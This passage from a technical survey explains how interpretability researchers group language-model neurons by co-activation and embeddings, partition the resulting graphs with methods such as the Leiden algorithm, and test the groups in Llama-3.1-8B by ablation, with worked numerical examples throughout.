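| 20% and 20% | 40,000 | 40,500 | 160 | 3.1 |

The neurons in the busy pair activate together more than a hundred times as often as those in the quiet pair, but their link is much weaker. They activate together only 1.25% more often than expected by chance, compared with 60% for the quiet pair.

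Shilov and colleagues weight each link by its z-score and keep it only if the z-score is at least 8 and the two neurons coincided at least five times. The threshold needs to be higher than the 2 or 3 that is enough in many experiments, because the 30 layers contain 430,080 neurons and therefore about 92 billion pairs. If all the pairs were unrelated, more than 100 million would still pass a threshold of 3 by chance, but practically none would pass 8, as long as the counts are large enough for the normal curve to apply.

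The minimum count of coincidences is needed because the z-score is unreliable for pairs of neurons that are rarely active. Suppose two unrelated neurons are each active on 100 inputs out of a million. The expected number of coincidences is 0.01, so a single one gives a z-score of 9.9. About one such pair in a hundred would have a coincidence by chance, so without the minimum count, a graph built from billions of pairs would fill with false links.

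A z-score measures how sure we can be that a link exists, not how strong it is. With ten million inputs instead of one million, the busy pair would fire together 405,000 times against an expected 400,000, for a z-score of 9.9. The pair would then pass the threshold of 8, although the relation between the neurons hasn't changed. Enlarging the corpus without raising the threshold therefore lets in weaker links.

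Dividing the z-score by √N removes this effect and gives the ordinary correlation between the two neurons' on/off records. This correlation is tiny in both cases: 0.0086 for the quiet pair and 0.0031 for the busy one. Even in the quiet pair, the more common neuron is inactive on 96.8% of the inputs that activate the rarer one. It would be odd to say that these two neurons represent the same concept, however certain we are that their activity is correlated.

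### Dividing the graph into groups

A good partition puts strong links inside groups and leaves few between them. A score for partitions also has to penalise large groups somehow, because putting every neuron in one group would leave no links between groups.

Modularity, the most popular score, compares the number of links inside each group with the number expected if the graph were rewired at random while every neuron kept its number of links. If the graph has m links and the neurons in group c have K_c link ends in total, the expected number of links inside the group is K_c²/(4m). Modularity is the actual number minus the expected number, summed over all groups and usually divided by m.

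Because m describes the whole graph, whether maximizing modularity merges two groups depends on the size of the rest of the graph. This is called the resolution limit. For example, suppose a graph is a ring of five-neuron cliques, with all the neurons in a clique linked to each other and a single link joining each clique to the next. The obvious groups are the cliques, and maximizing modularity finds them if there are 20. With 30 cliques, modularity is higher when neighbouring cliques are merged in pairs. The resolution limit would be a serious problem in a graph of several hundred thousand neurons, where most of the interesting groups may have fewer than ten members.

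Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed a score without this problem, the Constant Potts Model. It charges a fixed price for every pair of neurons in a group:

H = Σ_c [e_c − γ n_c(n_c − 1)/2]

Here e_c is the total weight of the links inside group c, n_c is the number of neurons in it, n_c(n_c − 1)/2 is the number of pairs, and γ is the resolution parameter. Two sets of neurons should stay in one group only if the average link weight between them, counting missing links as zero, is at least γ. In a ring of any length, the cliques merge if γ is below 0.04, because a merger would add 25 pairs with only one link among them.

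For example, suppose that neurons A and B have a link of weight 300, as do C and D, and the other four pairs have links of weight 60. With γ at 100, two groups of two score (300 − 100) + (300 − 100) = 400, while one group of four scores 840 − 6 × 100 = 240, so two groups are better. With γ at 50, two groups score 500 and one group scores 840 − 6 × 50 = 540, so one group is better.

Both answers could be right, because A, B, C and D could be two groups for opening and closing a bracket and also one group for brackets. In *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues (2008) studied a related score and knew of no principle for choosing the resolution in advance. They also doubted that any single setting could find all the groups in a graph when they vary a lot in size.

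In Llama, different resolutions found groups for quite different prompts, up to a point. Shilov and colleagues tried 14 settings of the resolution parameter γ and measured the share of new prompts on which at least one group passed their tests, which involve switching neurons off. The best single setting, 256, reached 5.7%. Using 128 and 512 together reached 8.1%, and pooling six settings from 32 to 1,024 reached 10.3%. Pooling all 14 reached only 10.4%.

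The links in this graph are z-scores, so γ is on the same scale. If the z-scores follow the formula above, then with ten million inputs, a γ of 256 requires an average correlation of about 0.08 between the members of a group, and a γ of 1,024 requires about 0.32. The minimum correlation for keeping a link is much lower, about 0.0025, so the partition rules out most of the weak relations.

### How the Leiden algorithm searches

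A large graph has too many partitions to try them all, so programs search for a good one step by step. The Louvain algorithm was the standard choice for a long time. It starts with every node in its own group and moves single nodes between groups as long as this raises the score. Then it treats each group as one node and repeats the process.

This can leave a group in two halves with no link between them, when the node that connected them moves to another group. The remaining nodes stay put because moving any one of them wouldn't improve the grouping. The algorithm then merges the two halves into a single node and can no longer separate them. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) found that up to 16% of the groups in its experiments were disconnected in this way and up to 25% were badly connected.

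Their Leiden algorithm, which Shilov and colleagues use, adds a step. After moving the nodes, it splits each group back into single nodes and merges only those with good connections to the rest of the group. A group that has become disconnected stays in pieces, which can then move separately. The algorithm guarantees that every group is internally connected and that merging any two groups would not raise the score. If it runs until nothing changes, moving any part of a group elsewhere wouldn't raise it either.

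None of this guarantees the best possible partition. The search also makes random choices, so two runs on the same graph can produce different groups. Running it several times and checking which neurons stay together would show which groups depend on those choices. A group that is stable across runs may still be an artefact of the corpus or of the rule for counting neurons as active.

### One group per neuron

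The Leiden algorithm puts each neuron in exactly one group. This is probably too restrictive, since some neurons, like the "John" neuron in Llama, matter in unrelated contexts.

Suppose neuron X has a link of 300 to each of four other neurons, A, B, C and D. A and B also have a link of 300 to each other, as do C and D, and there are no other links. With γ at 150, two partitions tie for the best score, 600. One puts X in a group with A and B and leaves C and D as a second group, while the other puts X with C and D and leaves A and B as the second group. The algorithm has to pick one, and a reader will conclude that X has nothing to do with the other pair. If X matters for both pairs, the group without it is incomplete and may fail a test that the full group would have passed.

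Researchers often accept this for convenience. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), which groups neurons by the similarity of their text descriptions, confines each neuron to one group "for practicality". Shilov and colleagues list it as a limitation. Pooling the groups from several resolutions lets a neuron belong to more than one group, but this probably helps most with nested groups, such as brackets in general and closing brackets. It helps less with a neuron that belongs to two unrelated groups of the same size, because each resolution still places it in only one of them.

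Some scores allow groups to overlap. The one Mostafa and Mondal used lets a neuron belong partly to each group, in proportion to the weight of its links there. A neuron with links totaling 300 to one group and 100 to another would belong three quarters to the first and one quarter to the second. This describes the graph better, but the links are still averages over all inputs, so they don't show on which inputs the neuron works with which group. Finding that out requires going back to the inputs and splitting the neuron's record before grouping.

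### From counts to positions

Embeddings represent each neuron as a vector instead of a node in a graph. The simplest kind needs no training, because a neuron's vector is its list of activations on a set of test inputs, which is its column in the activation matrix. *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (Lu and Perer, 2022) does this for the neurons of a mammogram classifier, using each neuron's highest activation on each image. Each vector has one entry per image, which is unwieldy for a large dataset, and finding each neuron's neighbours takes many comparisons.

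Two systems from Georgia Tech learned short vectors for neurons instead. Both date from when most of this work was on image classifiers, where a neuron is a filter that scans the whole picture and produces a map of where it responds. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) treated two relations between neurons separately. It clustered neurons from the same layer whose maps light up in the same places, such as several neurons for dog faces. It also learned an embedding that placed neurons close together if they tend to respond to the same pictures, so a neuron for dog faces would be near one for dog tails. The method avoids comparing all pairs of neurons, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

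Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, turned the embedding into a tool for comparing networks, called ConceptEvo, which they had first released in 2022. It works like this:

1. For each neuron, collect the ten images that activate it most.
2. For each image, list the neurons that have it among their ten, shuffle the list, and take neighbours in the shuffled list as pairs. Repeat this many times. Two neurons that share more images will form a pair more often.
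3. Give each neuron a random vector with 30 numbers and adjust the vectors to reduce a loss.
4. Sort the finished vectors into groups with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until they settle.

For a pair of neurons n and m, the loss is

−log σ(v_n · v_m) − Σ_r log(1 − σ(v_n · v_r)) − Σ_r log(1 − σ(v_m · v_r))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and each r is a neuron picked at random. There are three random neurons for each sum. The first term gets smaller as the vectors of a real pair point the same way. If their dot product is 2, it contributes 0.13, compared with 0.69 if the dot product is zero. The other terms do the reverse for random pairs, and a dot product of 2 there costs 2.13.

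These random pairs, called negative samples, are necessary because with only real pairs, the vectors could all grow long and point in one direction. The loss would then be almost zero, but the embedding would contain no information. Negative samples serve roughly the same purpose as expected counts in a graph, since they make closeness depend on sharing more images than random neurons do. Busy neurons are already less of a problem here because every neuron gets exactly ten images, but a neuron's less common behaviours may not appear among those ten.

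ConceptEvo places a neuron from another network on the same map by learning a vector for each image, then averaging the vectors of the images that activate the neuron most. The map can show problems that develop during training. For example, in one classifier trained with too high a learning rate, nearly all the neurons in the last convolutional layer ended up responding to backgrounds.

The groups looked sensible to people. Given five neurons from one group and a random intruder, 260 participants marked the ones that belonged together. Their choices separated members from intruders with an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But this only tests whether the neurons' images look alike, and neurons that respond to similar images could still serve different purposes in the network.

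Embeddings don't get rid of the one-group problem either. A neuron that responds to both dogs and cars is pulled towards both groups and ends up between them. Park and colleagues count this as an advantage because it represents a many-to-many relation, but it is less of an advantage when k-means then assigns the neuron to the group with the nearest centre. Neurons for something unrelated could also lie between dogs and cars, and they would appear to be the ones most closely related to it.

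Some methods group neurons without using co-activation. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) tried sorting the neurons of GPT-2 large by a single score, which measures how strongly each neuron responds to an average vector for a concept such as hate speech. Two neurons with the same score may never be active on the same text, so such a group is weak evidence of which neurons work together.

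### Splitting one neuron's examples

The alternative to placing a neuron between two groups is to split it. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) did this for image classifiers by clustering the images that activate a neuron most, based on the activations they produce in the whole layer. The images for one mixed neuron formed two clusters, while those for another neuron formed only one. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) similarly clusters a neuron's top image patches, then proposes two concepts for each cluster and tests them.

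When clustering by everything in the layer, most of it may be irrelevant to the neuron. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, tried to keep only the information the neuron uses. A neuron multiplies each coordinate of its input by a weight and adds up the products. Foote keeps the products as a vector instead of adding them. A neuron therefore has a separate vector for each input, whereas ConceptEvo gives each neuron a single vector.

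Suppose a neuron has weights (2, 2, 0), and two texts give it the inputs (3, 0, 5) and (0, 3, 5). The weighted sum is 6 for both. Foote measures distance as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The raw inputs are only 0.26 apart because both have a 5 in the third place, where the neuron's weight is 0. Multiplying the inputs by the weights element by element gives (6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0), which are 1 apart. Foote merges clusters while their average distance is below 0.5, so the raw inputs would go into one cluster and the products into two.

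Foote applied this to GPT-2 small with 10,000 texts. For each neuron he collected up to 100 examples that activated it to at least 75% of its known maximum. He took the first ones he found rather than the strongest, to get more variety. One neuron in the seventh layer had six clusters, two of them about numbers of events, and he found that neurons with several related behaviours were common. Another neuron had a main behaviour and a rare one in a ratio of almost 50 to 1, so anyone reading only its top twenty examples would probably have missed the rare one.

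Over all neurons, the typical distance within clusters fell from 0.31 with raw inputs to 0.21 with products, and the distance between clusters rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The clusters are tighter and better separated, but they aren't necessarily correct. Multiplying by the weights changes all the distances, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing before and after.

A more serious objection is that the residual stream has no preferred axes. Rotating the first two coordinates of the example by 45 degrees, for both the inputs and the weights, changes the weights to (2.83, 0, 0) and the inputs to (2.12, −2.12, 5) and (2.12, 2.12, 5). The neuron's weighted sum is still 6 for both texts, so its behavior is unchanged. But the products are now (6, 0, 0) for both texts, so the two clusters merge into one. If the axes are nearly arbitrary, some of what this method finds is arbitrary too.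 Repeating the clustering after a random rotation would show how much. Tigges and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the earlier neurons that drove each firing, which doesn't depend on the stream's coordinates.

### Grouping the pieces

Once each neuron has been split into pieces, the pieces can be grouped across neurons. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers. It starts from the output for one class and works backwards, keeping at each layer only the neurons that most influence those above, usually 16 for each neuron above. It clusters the 50 image patches that most activate each kept neuron, averages each cluster into one vector, and then clusters the averages from all the neurons together. A neuron belongs to every group that contains one of its averages.

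Suppose neuron 1 responds to petals and bees, neuron 2 only to petals, and neuron 3 to bees and green backgrounds. Their pieces form a petal group with neurons 1 and 2, a bee group with neurons 1 and 3, and a background group with neuron 3 alone. Partitioning whole neurons couldn't produce these groups, because each neuron would belong to only one.

Cao and colleagues decide whether a picture contains a group's concept by dividing each member neuron's activation by its maximum and taking the geometric mean. Three members at 0.9 give a score of 0.9, but if one of them drops to 0.01, the score falls to 0.2. A neuron that responds to several concepts therefore can't raise the score alone, and the other members determine which of its meanings applies. In the image classifier ResNet50, they found groups for bees, pink petals and green backgrounds that contributed to the class "bee". Many pictures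 that the network wrongly classified as bees scored high on petals and backgrounds. Switching off those groups changed the predictions drastically, while switching off random neurons had little effect.

The method depends on splitting each neuron correctly. It chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares how close examples are to their own cluster and to the nearest other cluster. This score isn't defined for a single cluster, so a neuron with one behaviour may well be split in two. That does little harm if both pieces then join the same group. Missing a rare behaviour is worse, because no later step can recover it. Cao and colleagues work on one class at a time, which keeps the number of neurons small. In a language model with no classes, hundreds of thousands of neurons would have to be split before they could be grouped.

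### What a group can mean

Neurons can end up in one group for at least three reasons:

- They are duplicates. Several neurons in InceptionV1 respond to dog faces, and two of them light up on the same part of the picture.
- They respond to parts of one thing, such as a dog's face and its tail.
- They respond to different things that occur in the same contexts, such as the word "theorem" and a LaTeX command.

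Strictly, only duplicate neurons represent the same concept. Neurons for parts of a dog may feed into a later neuron for the whole dog, in which case they belong to one computation. Neurons that only share a context may have no connection inside the network.

A strong link between two neurons may reflect only a shared context. Suppose 250,000 of a corpus's million inputs are mathematical, and two neurons are each active on 4% of those and on no others. If they fire independently within the mathematical inputs, they coincide about 400 times. Each is active on 1% of the whole corpus, so the expected number of coincidences if they were independent across the corpus is only 100. The z-score is about 30, far above the quiet pair's 8.6, and it comes entirely from the shared topic.

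Calculating the expected counts within each topic and adding them up corrects this. Here the expected count among the mathematical inputs is 400, which matches the neurons' actual count, so the link disappears. A link between duplicates would remain. But it is hard to decide what counts as a topic. Mathematics includes proofs and word problems, and if we keep dividing topics, each set of inputs becomes so narrow that real concepts disappear too.

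It also helps to know how often each neuron is active when the other is. Duplicates should nearly always be active together, unless they have different thresholds or the top-five rule leaves one of them out. If one neuron is active on almost all of the other's inputs but not the other way round, the first may represent something more general, such as dogs where the second represents poodles. One can also check whether both neurons respond at the same place in an image, or at the same token in a text rather than only in the same document. Counting only at the last token removes part of the ambiguity, though a neuron that responds to the topic of a whole document can still be active there.

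Changing the input gives better evidence of whether two neurons respond to the same thing than counting their co-activations. If painting over the dog's tail stops only one neuron from activating, the two respond to different parts of the dog. For a language model, one can replace a word and keep the topic. One can also compare the neurons' output vectors. Duplicates should promote the same words, while neurons for "theorem" and for LaTeX commands should promote different ones. This comparison also works for neurons in different layers, for most pairs of layers.

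Pair counts also don't show how many members of a group are active at once. Suppose each pair among three neurons is active together on 300 inputs. All three neurons might be active on the same 300 inputs, or each pair might have its own 300 inputs, with the three never all active at once. If each neuron is active equally often in both cases, the graphs are identical. So it helps to go back to the inputs and count how many members of each group are active on each one.

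### Why a map can't settle it

Many of these systems draw the neurons as dots on a flat map, but clumps on the map may not correspond to concepts. A plane can hold at most three points that are all equally far from each other, while a 30-dimensional space can hold 31. When software reduces 30 dimensions to two, some neurons that were far apart must therefore end up close together, or the reverse.

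*Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (Krug, Ratul and colleagues, 2022) compares 11 ways of laying out the 128 neurons of a small network that reads handwritten digits. One method split neurons that are active together into several separate regions. Another left gaps between neurons, and colouring in the gaps made a minority of highly active neurons look like a majority. One of the paper's own layouts came from a co-activation graph that linked the 7.5% most similar pairs of neurons, with extra links to join any disconnected parts. The criteria for a good map included a round shape without holes, like the maps of brain activity that inspired the work. That shape makes a map easier to look at, but it isn't evidence about the network.

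Even a perfect map wouldn't show why two neurons are close together, because it has only one kind of distance. Neurons may be neighbours because they are duplicates, because they detect parts of the same thing, or because the things they detect appear in the same contexts. In NeuroCartography's map of InceptionV1, one neuron for dog faces lies well away from the other dog-face neurons, next to neurons for furry heads and furry bodies. Its position is a reason to examine it, but finding out why it lies there requires going back to its images and activations.

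## Testing neuron groups by switching neurons off

Neurons can be active together without sharing a function, so a group found in a co-activation graph is only a guess about how the network works. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) describes three possibilities. The group's members may carry out a function jointly. They may respond to the same upstream signal but contribute little to the output. Or they may all add a similar signal that the rest of the network cancels, in which case removing them could even help. The graph can look the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires switching the neurons off and checking how the predictions change. Shilov and colleagues did this for thousands of groups in Llama-3.1-8B.

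### The candidates

The candidates came from their co-activation graph, partitioned at six resolutions. The graph rests on each neuron's attribution at the last token of a prompt,

a = |h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the model's top prediction. The gradient is the rate at which the log-probability of ŷ changes with h, so multiplying it by h estimates how much the log-probability would change if h went to zero. (The estimate assumes that the relation is a straight line, which is only roughly true.) A neuron with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.05, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 2 scores 1. The second neuron is a tenth as active, but switching it off should matter twenty times as much.

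Seventeen neurons were each among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of the prompts. Shilov and colleagues removed these "always-on" neurons from the groups after partitioning, kept groups of up to 128 neurons, and tested these groups on about 8.9 million new prompts from the same mix of sources. They tested a group on a prompt only if at least one of its neurons was among the top five in its layer on that prompt.

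### Three tests

Each test sets some neurons to zero at the last token and measures how much the model's next-token distribution changes. The change is measured by the KL divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's original probability and q is its new one. If the model was originally certain of a word, a divergence of 0.2 means the word's probability has fallen to 82%, and 0.7 means it has fallen to about half.

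For a group C and a set of layers S, the tests are:

- Necessity: zero the members of C in S. The group passes if KL(p ‖ p without C) ≥ 0.7.
- Sufficiency: zero every MLP neuron in S except the members of C and the always-on neurons. The group passes if KL(p ‖ p with only C) ≤ 0.2.
- Layer necessity: zero every MLP neuron in S except the always-on neurons. The group passes if KL(p ‖ p without S) ≥ 0.7.

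A group explains a prompt if it passes all three in the same layers. These invented divergences show what would go wrong without each of them:

| The group | Group removed | Layers removed | Only the group kept | Fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| does the layers' work alone | 3 | 3 | 0.1 | nothing |
| lies in layers that don't matter here | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | necessity and layer necessity |
| has a duplicate in the same layers | 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 | necessity |
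| is one part of a larger mechanism | 3 | 3 | 2 | sufficiency |
| cancels other neurons in the same layers | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | layer necessity |

Sufficiency is uninformative by itself, because if a layer barely matters on some prompt, any group in it is sufficient, including an empty one. The last row can occur when some neurons promote a wrong word and the group suppresses it. Removing only the group then changes the prediction, but removing everything doesn't, so the layers as a whole contribute nothing that needs explaining on this prompt.

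A group can pass in only some of its layers. Shilov and colleagues listed the layers that contain its members and tested every unbroken run in that list, so a group with neurons in six layers has 21 chances to pass on each prompt. This catches groups that apply only in part, but it also makes an irrelevant group more likely to pass by luck.

### Vowels after "an"

The researchers most closely examined the group for words after "an". It passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an", so it seems to do little outside that context. Because those prompts include only the group's successes, they don't show whether it matters after "an" in general. To test that, the researchers sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them, and looked at the group's six neurons in layers 2 to 14. Before they changed anything, the model gave its top word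 an average probability of 0.57.

| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The six members | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six members and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top word was "essential", at 75%. With the group switched off, it was "crucial", at 33%. "Crucial" has a similar meaning but doesn't fit after "an", which suggests that the group helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel, while other parts of the model supply the meaning. The predictions hardly changed for a few prompts, such as ones ending in "to give you an", where the common phrase already makes "example" likely.

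Zeroing six neurons did more damage than zeroing nearly all 86,016 neurons in their layers. This may be because the six normally suppress words that some of the other neurons promote, and zeroing nearly all the neurons stops the promotion as well.

The 0.053 supports only a limited conclusion, because ten neurons stood in for 86,016 in only six of the model's 32 layers, and only at the last token. The attention blocks, the other 26 layers and everything the model had computed at earlier tokens kept working. The six neurons in the group therefore can't predict "essential" by themselves, but they can replace the MLP blocks of their own layers with some help from the four always-on neurons. Those four can't replace the blocks without the group, since the test of layer necessity keeps them too, but the group might well fail without them.

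### How many members a group needs

To see how the six neurons share the work, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group passes and zeroed everything else in the six layers except the always-on neurons. They then tried all 64 subsets of the group. Each neuron comes from a different layer, so the layer number is enough to identify it:

| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
| --- | --- |
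| None | 4.56 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect on its own, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. The same is true of each of the other neurons. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Someone who removed these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes switching off many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and this kind of redundancy may be one reason why.

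Another group, of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, copies names from earlier in the prompt. In a text about malware that disguises itself as Delta.exe, removing the group changed the next word from "Delta" to "location". Removing just one of its neurons, in layer 23, raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Both groups pass the same tests, but a list of members doesn't show that this group depends on a single neuron while any neuron in the previous group is dispensable.

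The size of a group can also be misleading. In his essay, Cammarata describes a group of 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B that matters for a riddle about *The Lion King*. Zeroing these neurons changes the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba", while zeroing 18 random neurons from the same layers barely affects the answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires. He didn't have the original 18, so he chose groups of 12 in three smaller models, using riddles with the same structure. Each riddle has an intermediate answer (in the *Lion King* riddle, Simba, the film's main character) and a final one (Scar). Instead of zeroing the neurons, he gave them the activations they have when the question asks only for the intermediate answer.

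This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, and random neurons never did. But the full 12 were rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* riddle, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident to begin with, compared with 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so that difference is only suggestive, though it makes sense that a less confident answer would be easier to change in several ways.

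The claim "These 18 neurons cause the answer" can therefore be true even if four of them, or a different four, would be enough. The "an" group's size of six depends on where the partition's boundary fell, and two neurons would have passed as sufficient on the average prompt.

### How much the groups explain

Pooled over the six resolutions, the groups explain at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the new prompts. A single group explains at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts and at least twelve on 3.3%. Groups of at most 16 neurons, well below the limit of 128, still reach 6.7%.

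These percentages are shares of prompts and don't measure how much of each prediction the groups account for. The 10.3% includes prompts on which a group accounts for only one of 32 layers, so the groups must explain a much smaller share of the model's whole computation.

Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort 5,281 groups into classes to find out what the groups do. These were the groups from one resolution that each explained at least ten prompts.

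| Class | Share of explained prompts | Share of groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Sub-word completion | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Most of these behaviours are fairly shallow. One group promotes "each" when the phrase "each other" is coming, another closes parentheses, and another makes the word "fraction" less likely. Some groups contribute to calculations, and removing 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 changed the model's factorisation of 799 from the correct 17 × 47 to 17 × 43. But retrieval and computation together make up less than 3% of the explained prompts. Grammar has few groups, but they apply very widely, which is the reverse of common phrases. The labels are only a rough guide,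 because a language model assigned them from examples and may have missed inconsistencies within a group.

Common behaviours are easier for the method to find, which may partly explain why they are prominent in the results. Shilov and colleagues speculate that it is useful for a network to reserve a few neurons for something it does constantly and must get exactly right, but they haven't tested this.

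Some of the other 90% of prompts may involve groups that the method missed. The corpus may contain too few similar prompts, the scores may pick the wrong neurons, or the partition may assign a shared neuron to another group. Coverage was almost the same on new prompts as on the prompts used to build the graph, so the groups aren't just fitted to particular prompts. But the new prompts came from the same sources, and coverage could be quite different for text such as medical records or chat transcripts.

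It's also possible that many predictions don't depend on any small, recurring group. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six separate tasks instead of a mixed corpus. For each task, in each of five models, they listed the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution on each of 1,000 examples, then kept the neurons that appeared in at least half of the lists. These shared neurons typically made up only about 4% of each example's list. They mattered mostly for their own task. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than zeroing another task's neurons did. But most of the neurons that mattered on one addition problem, for example, didn't recur on most of the others, so no method that looks for recurring groups would find them.

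### Activity or influence

Shilov and colleagues' graph links neurons that are influential together, not ones that are merely active together. To measure how much this choice matters, they ran a smaller version of the whole procedure eight times, with one million prompts per run and a different score each time for picking the top five neurons in each layer. They tested the groups from every run in the same way, on the same 850,000 or so prompts.

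| Score used to pick neurons | Prompts explained |
| --- | --- |
| Activation × gradient of the model's top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
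| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Baseline: groups from the first row, with their members shuffled | 2.91% |

The details of the gradient make little difference, but leaving it out cuts coverage by almost three quarters. Standardising the activations or weighting them by the output vector didn't help, even though this corrects for the usual objection to raw activation, that some neurons always have large activations or long output vectors. Activation doesn't show whether the rest of the network responds to the neuron on a given prompt. Some highly active neurons may write information that only later tokens will use, which these tests can't measure.

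This is the best evidence so far against grouping language-model neurons by plain co-activation. But the last two rows don't show whether such groups are better than random ones, because the baseline consists entirely of neurons that attribution had picked out as influential. Shilov and colleagues made it by taking the attribution-based groups that had explained at least one prompt and swapping members between groups within each layer, which kept each group's size and layers the same. Some of the shuffled groups may pass because they still contain one critical neuron, like the one in the copying group. Activation-based groups don't have the advantage of being built from neurons already picked out as influential. Shuffling their own members, or drawing random neurons from the same layers, would show more clearly whether they beat chance.

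The baseline does show that the grouping matters, so knowing which neurons are influential isn't enough. The same neurons explain 9.94% of prompts in their original groups and 2.91% after the shuffle.

The tests partly favour attribution, because they zero neurons and activation times gradient estimates the effect of doing so. But the groups had to work on new prompts, and a high score for each member doesn't guarantee that the group can replace its layers. A score that predicts the effect of removing a neuron is the right kind for finding neurons that the network uses. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) also found that attribution methods were substantially better than activation at identifying which single neurons matter.

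One weakness of attribution is that different ways of computing it give different results. Li and Subramani used two methods, and of the neurons that at least one method selected for the same task, only 16% were selected by both.

Plain co-activation did better in Xu's experiments, which grouped attention heads instead of neurons. Xu recorded how sharply each head focused on a single token, clustered the heads that tended to be focused on the same inputs, and switched off one cluster in each model. In two ordinary models with about a billion parameters, this did more damage than switching off random heads. However, Xu used existing labels of what the heads do to choose the number of clusters and the cluster to test, so these results don't show that unsupervised clustering is enough. One of the two models was also right only 1% of the time on one of the two kinds of text before any heads were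 switched off, so its accuracy there could hardly fall. In a third model, a mixture of experts, the clustering was statistically sound, but removing the cluster improved the predictions, so a strong correlation can't replace the test of switching heads off.

### What zero does to a neuron

Setting a neuron to zero replaces its activation with a value that, for some neurons, is unusual. Yavuz tested this kind of intervention in Qwen3-0.6B, using questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random ones had no effect. The reduction also appeared on reworded questions and on ten new ones. These results suggested that the selected neurons held knowledge about capitals, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions didn't change the answers at all. The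 activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model relied on the neurons' output much as it would on a constant, and there was no sign that they carried information about the particular question.

A group that contributes only a constant could pass all three tests on Llama. Removing the group or its layers would hurt the prediction, and keeping the group would preserve it. Excluding always-on neurons removes the most obvious candidates, but a constant contribution can also matter only in some contexts. This seems most likely for token-suppression groups, which make up nearly a fifth of the total. If a neuron always suppresses the word "fraction" by the same amount, removing it changes the prediction only where "fraction" is plausible, so the neuron appears to respond to those contexts. Replacing the group's activations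 with values from unrelated prompts would distinguish a constant contribution from a response to context, but Shilov and colleagues used only zeros.

Zeroing a unit generally has two effects. It removes the unit's information about the input, and it can feed later layers a value that misleads them. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects deletion and spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replaced each unit's output with the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something. For the median unit, the constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, so most of the unit's apparent importance under zeroing came from the zero value rather than the missing information.

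Spoofing can make a group or a layer look necessary when it isn't. It makes the sufficiency test harder to pass, because the model has to keep its prediction with some 86,000 neurons set to zero, which should disturb it if anything does. The "an" group's sufficiency result of 0.053 is therefore more convincing than the 4.99.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of replacement value often makes little difference. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with each neuron's average instead of zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.988 between the effects of using zero and using an average in five models, including a Llama model. This is weaker support than it seems, because the paper describes its replacement value as an average over all units in all layers, which can be close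 to zero even if many individual units are usually far from it.

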